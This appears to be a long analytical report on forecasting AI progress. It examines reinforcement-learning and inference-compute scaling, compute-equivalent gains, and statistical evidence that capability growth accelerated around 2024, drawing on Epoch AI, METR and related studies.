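A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Programmers may be able to find it by running tests, but medicine, law and most research have no quick check, so the user gets the model's first answer. In these fields, raising the rate of correct answers from one attempt in ten to nine in ten makes an unusable tool usable.

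Reliability matters even more when tasks have several parts. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, the first 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 34.5 to 74.4 percent. If errors were independent, the model would complete a task requiring five such correct answers 0.5 percent of the time before training and 23 percent after. This gain would raise METR's time horizon, which is based on completed tasks rather than on whether any of many attempts succeeds.

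*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out, however, that extra inference compute helps most on problems a model solves only occasionally. Training that eliminates those occasional successes makes the model worse for systems that generate many candidates and check them, even as its ordinary score rises.

### Compute-equivalent gain

These experiments report gains in points on particular tests. To compare these gains with those from more pretraining, forecasters convert them into compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure nine months before o1 appeared. If a model trained with compute C and the new method scores as well as a model optimally trained with compute C′ without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

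The survey includes no new experiments and often gives only a lower bound on a method's gain, meaning how many times more pretraining compute would produce the same improvement. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so its gain on those tests was above 20. Most gains in the survey were above 5 and many were above 20, while the extra training typically used less than 1 percent as much compute as pretraining.

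| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of extra training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |
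| Training on cleaned technical text, plus majority voting | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | Over 64 times |

The gain of 3,900 in the table measures only how well InstructGPT follows instructions. It doesn't mean that InstructGPT was as good overall as a model with 3,900 times the compute. The gain is so large because base models are bad at following instructions and more pretraining hardly helps. Still, anyone who read these estimates in December 2023 had reason to expect large improvements that would not show up in pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues predicted that such methods would keep appearing and that developers would combine them.

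Epoch AI applied the idea to reasoning models in August 2025. It fitted an S curve from pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reaches a reasoning model's score. It then calculated the gain by dividing that figure by the compute of the model that the reasoning model presumably came from. For o1 over GPT-4o, the gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for several pairs of OpenAI and Claude models, on that test and two mathematics tests, lay between 1 and 100, with a central value of about 10. A gain of 10 equals one row of the Chinchilla table, but Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely used less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from.

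The method isolates the effect of reasoning training only if both models had the same pretraining. Epoch AI had to guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The guess looks more plausible now, because the losses Anthropic published in 2026 are nearly identical for the two models. Pretraining methods also improved across the models used to fit the curve, which makes extra compute look more effective than it is. The true gain from reasoning may therefore be larger than tenfold.

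Some of the gain comes from thinking longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could divide the total gain into two roughly equal factors. The factors multiply, so an overall gain of 10 means about 3.2 from each. The split doesn't fully isolate the effect of longer thinking, because even without extended thinking the newer model writes two to three times as much as the old one.

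The gains vary widely across tests, and this variation matters as much as the average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on a mock AIME exam as on GPQA Diamond. About a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed almost no improvement, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks favour problems with checkable answers, the same kind that suit this training. A factor of ten is therefore a fair summary for mathematics and science exams but probably too high for work in general.

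### What a test of the base model could have revealed

If reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the pretrained model already has, forecasters could in principle have detected them earlier by recording pass@256 instead of pass@1, or by briefly fine-tuning each new base model before testing it. A hint came in 2024, when GPT-4o solved far more ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by writing many candidate programs than by answering directly. The fine-tuning test in *s1* would have been harder to run before reasoning models existed, because its thousand examples came from such a model.

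Even a perfect record of pass@k would have given forecasters only a rough idea of how much models could improve, and no idea when. Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.2 percent with one attempt and 69.1 percent with 256, so a forecaster could have correctly inferred that its one-attempt score had a lot of room to rise. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 28.3 percent. Across six versions of reinforcement learning, Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points between the trained models' pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. A forecaster who used pass@256 to predict the next pass@1 score would have overestimated it by about as much as one who extrapolated from earlier pass@1 scores might have underestimated it.

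If the training creates new abilities, no measurement of the base model would have been enough to forecast them. Qwen3-4B scored zero on Manufactoria before two training runs. The run with pass-or-fail rewards failed, while the one that added a warm-up with partial credit succeeded. Forecasters might have gotten some warning from success rates on single steps, if they knew which steps a solution needed. Otherwise they have to predict the training methods, based on what earlier methods added and how gains grow with more reinforcement learning.

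A base model's frequent success over many attempts is good evidence that later training can make an ability reliable, but complete failure is weak evidence that it can't. In response, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer" for dangerous capabilities, in which developers introduce protections before a model reaches the level they worry about. Based on Epoch AI's range, a buffer equivalent to ten times the pretraining compute would cover the typical gain from the first reasoning models, but not the largest gains.

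## How gains grow with reinforcement learning and inference compute

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME with one answer per problem. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used while answering. The compute axes are logarithmic and the points lie close to straight lines, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount of accuracy. OpenAI added that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining".

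OpenAI's charts of accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and inference compute had no numbers on the compute axes. Toby Ord worked out the slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* by noting that each axis covers almost exactly a factor of 100, which a later version of the charts with relative values confirms. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, and longer thinking raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.69 for reinforcement learning and 1.39 for inference. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times the compute to raise accuracy from 20 to 80 percent.

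A chart from the launch of o3 fits this estimate. Accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning compute increased 10,000-fold from an early version of o1 to the finished o3. That is a gain of 0.76 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute.

The relative values don't show how much OpenAI had spent. The company could easily increase its training compute another hundredfold if the right-hand end of the training chart stood for $100,000 of computing, but not if it stood for $100 million. The charts also have no dates and cover only one exam.

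Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* that sampling an ordinary model repeatedly until one answer is right also gives a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, at least in the middle of the range. The inference chart therefore can't show how much better o1 was than this brute-force approach. Ord guesses that o1 was better, because otherwise OpenAI probably wouldn't have needed so long to develop it.

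### A scaling law for reinforcement learning

Outside researchers published the first large controlled study a year after o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on it. Most of their experiments trained one model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had held out from the same set, with 16 answers to each. The pass rate R after compute C followed an S curve:

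R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Early results can mislead because a version with a higher ceiling may improve more slowly at first. With room for about 14,000 tokens per answer, the fitted ceiling A was 0.610, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. With room for 32,000 tokens, A rose to 0.645 and C_mid to 11,272 GPU-hours, while B hardly changed at 1.89. The table shows the pass rates these values imply if both versions start at 30 percent, which is an invented figure.

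| GPU-hours | Pass rate, 14,000 tokens | Pass rate, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 8,000 | 58% | 42% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 32,000 | 61% | 60% |
| 64,000 | 61% | 63% |

A comparison of the two versions at 8,000 GPU-hours would have favored the one with the lower ceiling. Using a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, also raised the ceiling (A), to 0.71. Scout passed the small model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

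To test the law, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The later results were close to the predicted curve. The early fit put the ceiling at 64.5 percent and a fit to the whole run put it at 65.5, a difference within the 2 points they allow for random variation between runs. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, did much worse, putting the ceiling at 100 percent when fitted to almost the same data.

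These are good predictions over a short range of compute. Compute only doubled in this test and nearly tripled in a similar one with Scout, whereas forecasting o3 from o1 required extrapolating over a tenfold increase. The law also fails when training becomes unstable, as it did after about 6,000 GPU-hours with a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's. Even a perfect extrapolation leaves out gains from better methods. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent.

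The curve is also much steeper than OpenAI's. With B at 1.92, a model goes from 10 to 90 percent of its possible gain within a tenfold increase in compute, while o1 needed a hundredfold increase to go from 33 to 66 percent accuracy. Khatri and colleagues trained a small model repeatedly on the same problems. OpenAI presumably had a larger model and more problems, which would have made its gains last longer. Either way, a forecaster couldn't have used the slope measured in one setup to predict gains in the other.

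*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining loss strongly predicts a model's pass rate after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and does so better than it predicts the pass rate beforehand. But OpenAI changed the amount of reinforcement learning between GPT-4o and o3.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests scaling laws of a kind that forecasters did not have in 2024. The researchers first found the best training settings for each compute budget, then compared models of different sizes at equal compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done for pretraining. They checked each law's predictions at ten times the compute of the original experiments. At 100 times, they could do only one run, so they used the laws to plan it and compared its result with the prediction.

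### Why growth could be fast at first

At first, developers could increase reinforcement learning many times over without noticeably raising the total cost of training. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by 9 percent, and a second raises the new total by 82 percent. A third multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten. On a curve like o1's, each tenfold increase adds about the same gain in log-odds.

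Developers have published few figures on the share of compute they use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated this share for models from Microsoft and Nvidia in May 2025, and Khatri and colleagues give a figure for R1-Zero. Ord reproduces a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports what Cursor, which makes programming tools, disclosed about its model Composer 1.5.

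| Model | Reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Over 100% |

The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia are probably a poor guide to o1 or o3, because both companies first trained their models on solutions by other reasoning models. Epoch AI also gave 20 percent for the finished R1, using the cost estimate that proved about three times too high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every developer was still spending little on reinforcement learning. He said that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

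OpenAI released o3 about four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute for it. That figure almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning compute, which would grow a thousandfold a year at that rate. Epoch AI estimated that R1's reinforcement learning had taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest training runs used more than 10^26, a gap of only a little over two tenfold increases. If developers kept increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest runs by 2026. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning might slow as well.

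Epoch AI was roughly right about when the cheap growth would end. Only two months after the forecast, Grok 4 matched its pretraining compute with reinforcement learning compute, and Cursor exceeded that ratio after increasing reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the laboratories were focused on scaling reinforcement learning compute, and credited this scaling with major gains. By November, Lambert (2026) warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming unaffordable for outside researchers, much as pretraining had in early 2023.

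The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning depends on a model's total training compute as well as the share. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP in total, so reinforcement learning for those models used less compute than the largest training runs of 2025.

There is also little sign of the slowdown in capabilities that Epoch AI thought possible. Anthropic's Fable models gained 9.5 points on the AECI between June and the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI had allowed that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast after compute growth slowed. Pretraining also improved quickly in 2026, so the continued gains don't show that reinforcement learning kept its early pace.

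### Better thinking and longer thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord argues that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from their longer chains of thought. He compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumes was its base. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain between these models to longer chains of thought, but did not correct for the newer model's longer ordinary answers.

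Ord draws a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and reads off its score at the length the older model used. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain from better reasoning at equal length. He attributes the rest of the newer model's improvement to longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
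|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

A straight line can't be right for scores near 0 percent, like the older model's on the mock AIME. Ord also tried S curves for that test, and longer answers still accounted for most of the gain. These answers were up to 30 times as long, and a company must pay for that length every time someone uses the model.

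This is useful for estimating costs, but it doesn't mean reinforcement learning contributed only 4 points on the mock AIME. Models without this training gain little from thinking longer, so the older model probably couldn't have gained the other 45 points just by writing more.

Ord also considers reinforcement learning an inefficient use of compute, because a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. He also uses the slopes of o1's charts, along with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. From these, he calculates that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute, would require a million times more reinforcement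 learning compute.

Ord estimated that developers had already made one such increase by November 2025, which had at most doubled the cost of training, and that another would multiply the whole cost by about a million. He expected cheap reinforcement learning to produce perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5. Developers would then have to rely on models thinking for longer.

But the number of bits doesn't measure how valuable they are. R1-Zero gained 62 points on AIME for about 4 percent more training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also argues that the slopes come from few data points and that better methods can change them. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. The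 10,000-fold figure therefore describes OpenAI's early methods reasonably well, but it is a poor basis for predicting what later methods could do.

### The cost of completing a task

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt points out that models may use more tokens simply because they complete larger tasks. A model that uses twice as many tokens on a job that takes a person twice as long is no more expensive relative to that person. If progress depended mainly on longer thinking, the newest models should have become more expensive relative to the people whose work they do. Greenblatt, who had raised GPT-4o's ARC-AGI score by sampling thousands of programs, suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came without such an increase, but he illustrated the argument with invented data.

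A follow-up by another author, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, tests the idea on METR's tasks. It divides the estimated price of the tokens a model used by the cost of a person doing the same task. For successful attempts at tasks near each model's 50% time horizon, recent frontier models cost about 3 percent as much as a person, and that share has not risen as horizons have grown. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the author set no spending cap or one as low as 1/32 of the human cost.

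Ord found moderate evidence in METR's data that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. To estimate the hourly cost, he took the spending limit per task at which a model's time horizon stopped growing and divided it by that horizon. The follow-up argues that this greatly exaggerates the cost, because the limit has to cover successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but Ord's method requires a limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The exaggeration ranged from 9 to 64 times across models, so the estimates are also too erratic to reveal a trend.

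In the comments on Greenblatt's post, someone who appears to be Ord replied that the cost per hour could rise at some points even in Greenblatt's invented data. Greenblatt answered that METR's cost curves don't show the best result a model could achieve at each price.

The cost data mostly support Greenblatt on METR's tasks, but the 3 percent figure counts only successes, which may be unusually cheap. Including failures makes little difference for most models, but it raises the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, the models that produced the original jump, because their failed attempts were expensive. Ord's comparison also uses exam questions, which don't get longer from one model to the next, so extra tokens make each answer more expensive. A plausible reading is that longer thinking gave the first reasoning models a large one-time boost, while later progress on METR's tasks came mostly from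 completing larger tasks at a similar relative cost.

High costs at release may fall quickly. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost fell by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability generally falls five- to tenfold a year.

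By November 2026, inference compute had become harder to account for in forecasts. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models keep improving when given far more compute per task than they used in training. Testing such a model with an ordinary amount of compute can therefore badly underestimate what it can do, and forecasters also have to predict how much compute its users will give it.

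### What the charts revealed in September 2024

A forecaster who read the slopes off OpenAI's charts could have closely predicted o3's AIME score. o1 scored 74.4 percent, and ten times as much reinforcement learning would raise that to about 85 percent. If o3 also used three times as much inference compute, its score would rise to about 92 percent, and the o3 that OpenAI released scored 91.6. The threefold increase is an assumption, so the close match may be luck. No one could have made the same calculation for programming or ARC-AGI, because OpenAI had published no training curves for them.

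The date was much harder to predict. If OpenAI had increased reinforcement learning compute fourfold a year, the general rate for training compute, a tenfold increase would have taken about 20 months and put o3 in August 2026. OpenAI did it in about four months. The September charts fit both cases equally well because they don't show how much OpenAI had spent or how fast its spending was growing. Forecasters who knew that o1's reinforcement learning was cheap would have known that rapid growth was affordable, but they would still have had to guess how quickly OpenAI would pursue it.

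Amodei's essay and the release of R1 provided better clues in January 2025. Epoch AI soon concluded that results would get much better as laboratories raised their reinforcement learning budgets by another few orders of magnitude. OpenAI had announced o3 by then.

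## Statistical tests for a break in the trend

OpenAI's training charts could help forecast performance on one exam, but detecting a speedup in AI progress as a whole requires a long series of measurements and a test for a change in its growth rate. The most thorough public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which found an acceleration on three of four measures and concluded that reasoning models seemed to drive it. Other estimates also show an acceleration, but its size and cause are less certain.

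### Four measures and eight curves

Two of the measures, the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, already existed. Epoch AI extended the ECI back to GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and built the other two measures for the study. One combines several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and a mock AIME exam. The other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Both use nearly the same formula as the ECI but apply it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks.

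Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Bent line | A single line, or one with a break if the data justify it | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slowly accelerating |
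| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steadily accelerating |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Accelerating at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growing by a constant factor |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaching infinity at t₀ |

A flexible curve nearly always passes close to the points used to fit it, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the typical error over the next six months. Then it added one observation to the fitted data and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. Epoch AI had chosen six months as the main horizon in advance, and also checked the error for the next model alone and over 3, 9 and 12 months.

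For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. A straight line fitted to six leading models released by then, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, predicts a score of about 131 for mid-December 2024. o1 scored 142. At the line's rate, that 11-point error equals nearly three years of progress.

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so Epoch AI prepared four versions of the data: record-setting models, the main numbered releases of three companies, the best score available each day, and a daily series that rose smoothly between records. The general conclusions were the same for all four.

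The reasoning split performed best overall across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models had a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On any single measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well. Epoch AI checked this by dropping one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, and seeing whether a different curve performed best. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence for a particular shape. The shape matters for long forecasts because a pair of straight lines and a hyperbola can give similar forecasts for six months and then differ enormously.

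Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it separated reasoning models from the rest. In 2026 it knew which models belonged in which group, but nobody outside the AI labs could have fitted the second trend line in June 2024.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the statistical test could easily have missed a break.

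The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, fields with checkable answers that companies have targeted. Progress in law, management or writing may have sped up less, or not at all, and we could not tell from any of the four measures. A forecaster who applies the two- to threefold figure to all kinds of work assumes that AI improves as fast at all of them as it does at work that suits its training.

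### Other estimates of the acceleration

Epoch AI published a simpler analysis around the end of 2025. It took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two lines that meet at a break. After trying 5,000 dates, it put the break at 8 April 2024. The index grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90 percent interval for the ratio of the second rate to the first was 1.3 to 3.1.

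A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two criteria that penalise extra parameters. For each parameter, the Akaike criterion (AIC) adds 2 to the score, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) adds the logarithm of the number of observations, here 2.8. Lower scores are better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC against 48.8 for the straight line, which gives odds of about 13 to 1 in its favour, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC, which gives about 6 to 1. These odds are probably slightly too high, because searching over thousands of dates for the break gives the bent line more freedom than one extra parameter would.

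With data from September 2026, Epoch AI instead sorted the record-setting models by type. Reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and non-reasoning models by 6. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. The jump was 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

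The two pairs of figures differ mainly because of how Epoch AI fitted the lines. The earlier analysis included the rapid climb from Gopher to GPT-3.5, which raised the estimated rate before the break, while the later one started with GPT-4. The bent line also had to be continuous, so some of the jump appeared as a steeper slope, whereas separate lines can leave a gap at the break.

METR found a similar change in its time horizons. In early 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. The table gives the horizon's doubling time.

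| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the first row for version 1.1 combines old and new measurements. This row gives the familiar doubling time of seven months, which is the average since 2019. Since 2024 the logarithm of the horizon has grown 2.2 times as fast as that average, about the same as the ratio between the slopes of the two ECI lines. But the average already includes the faster growth since 2024. Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the horizons from METR's original tasks and found a smaller acceleration of 40 percent, with the break in October 2024.

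### Whether reasoning models were the cause

A break in April 2024 would come five months before the release of o1-preview. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, which also ends before the release. Taken literally, the interval would rule out public reasoning models as the start of the acceleration.

The break date is less certain than the interval suggests. Refitting the same 17 points with the break fixed at 12 September 2024 gives slopes of 9.1 and 16.8 and an AIC of 46.0. This fit is still better than a single straight line, and its AIC is only 2.4 higher than that of the April break, which gives odds of about three to one in favor of April. One of the early records also looks misdated. The 2025 list gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, but Epoch AI's later data give the May version 127.2 and the September version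 132.7. Replacing this record with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, moves the best-fitting date only to mid-May.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is a more serious problem for attributing the break to reasoning models. The best ECI score had risen only from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 without a long chain of thought, about two points above the line through GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. On METR's original tasks, its time horizon was 19 minutes, compared with 6 for Claude 3 Opus. The October version reached 30 minutes, longer than o1-preview's 22.

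Later non-reasoning models kept improving quickly. The best of them gained 11 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year averages a slow year and a fast one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is about a point below Epoch AI's non-reasoning line because that line also includes the fast year. Some of these models may have been trained on reasoning models' outputs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out before any public reasoning model.

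The slow progress in 2023 may be an estimation error. The interval for GPT-4's first version runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and the June 2023 version scored only 121.9. If GPT-4 was a few points weaker than its central estimate, progress was steadier in 2023 and the bend in 2024 was smaller.

Alternatively, Anthropic may have already trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on checkable programming tasks. In that case, reinforcement learning could have caused the acceleration even though long chains of thought came later. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split is not clean, because heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months, so release dates alone can't separate their effects.

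#### Models without a chain of thought

Researchers at Redwood Research and several other groups isolated one of these changes. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without letting them write any reasoning before the answer. They used 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas, and calculated a 50% time horizon in the same way as METR.

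Without a chain of thought, models' time horizon doubled every 373 days and reached only about three minutes for GPT-5.5. METR originally found that the horizon doubled every 182 days on software tasks, where models could reason in writing. The two series diverged after GPT-4. Ward and colleagues conclude that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning rather than from models doing more in a single pass.

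If the new training had mainly improved what models can do without written reasoning, the horizon without a chain of thought should have started growing faster too. Its slow growth is good evidence that the recent gains depend on written reasoning. The slow growth doesn't show how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers, because a reasoning model needs both.

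The comparison also changes more than the chain of thought. METR's tasks are mostly software projects for agents, while Redwood's are mostly shorter questions, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times. Reasoning models don't usually have to answer at once, so forcing them to may make them look weaker than they are. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time, 167 to 691 days, includes METR's estimate of 182. As a check, Ward and colleagues measured difficulty by how many tokens the reasoning model o3-mini needed, and got a doubling time of 437 days with a narrower interval of 341 to 571. But that horizon is in tokens, not human time, so we can't compare it directly with METR's. A better test would run the same models on the same tasks with and without a chain of thought.

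### Whether the scales produced the bend

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects that no existing scale measures equal steps in ability. If one student gets six questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50 percent better. The ECI gets its units from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S curve, differing only in position and steepness. Without this assumption, the scores give little more than a ranking of the models.

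Benchmark designers also build tests to separate the current leading models, so the tests change along with the capabilities they measure. If scores on the new tests don't follow the assumed curve, steady progress can look like an acceleration. METR's time horizon has a related problem. It grows roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks, so its logarithm is close to being another test score. Lewis concludes that the 2024 bends in the ECI and the time horizon may share a cause in how they are measured, in which case the two bends don't confirm each other.

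METR's revision shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 138 minutes on the original tasks, doubling every 188 days, and from 3.5 to 214 minutes on the new tasks, doubling every 148 days. METR had people's actual working times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

The ECI and Anthropic's version of it, the AECI, differ in a similar way. Both set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but from o3 to Claude Fable 5 the ECI rises by 15 points and the AECI by 21. The AECI uses test settings more favourable to Claude, which probably explains some of this gap.

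The objection is convincing against precise comparisons of slopes. Non-reasoning records on the ECI range from 126 to 138 and reasoning records from 137 to 162, so Epoch AI measured the two slopes on almost separate parts of the scale. If a point above 137 represented less than half as much ability as a point below it, the difference in slope would disappear.

The objection is weaker against the jump. Rescaling can change the distance between two models' scores but not their order, and o1 scores higher than GPT-4.5 even though o1 has a higher pretraining loss. A forecaster can therefore be confident that something other than pretraining raised scores, but less confident that progress afterwards was 2.2 times as fast. Epoch AI also used nearly the same formula for the WeirdML V2 index and found no bend, so the formula doesn't produce one by itself.

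### Further breaks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since found two more breaks, both in measurements related to AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. In each of eight tasks, the model has 40 hours on one H100 chip to improve a machine-learning system. It proposes experiments, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same limits, and the best of their attempts served as the baseline.

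The main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the expert needs to reach a score divided by the time a model needs to reach the same score. If a model's run ends after 40 hours and the expert reached the model's final score in 10, the model's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half as long as the expert.

Frontier models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. To find the break, Jaffe and Sherburn compared fitting one line to the trend with fitting two, split at each possible date. They used simulated samples to account for having searched over many dates. The best-fitting break was on 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (p < 0.001). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3.

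They also compared final scores, ignoring how quickly each model had reached them. This measure doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break (p = 0.12). The two measures may differ because experiments bring diminishing improvements. If an expert reaches 90 percent of their final score after 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach the rest, a model that improves from 90 to 100 percent of the expert's score raises its multiplier from 0.25 to 1. The same runs can therefore show a dramatic acceleration or none, depending on the measure, which supports Lewis's point about scales.

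The break also appears when Jaffe and Sherburn plot the multiplier against the ECI, so the ECI's own break does not fully explain it. The multiplier used to double with every 15.7 ECI points and has recently doubled with every 4.6. But the eight tasks are easy to check and run on a single chip, and the researchers trust the trend more than any one model's multiplier.

#### Anthropic's models since October 2025

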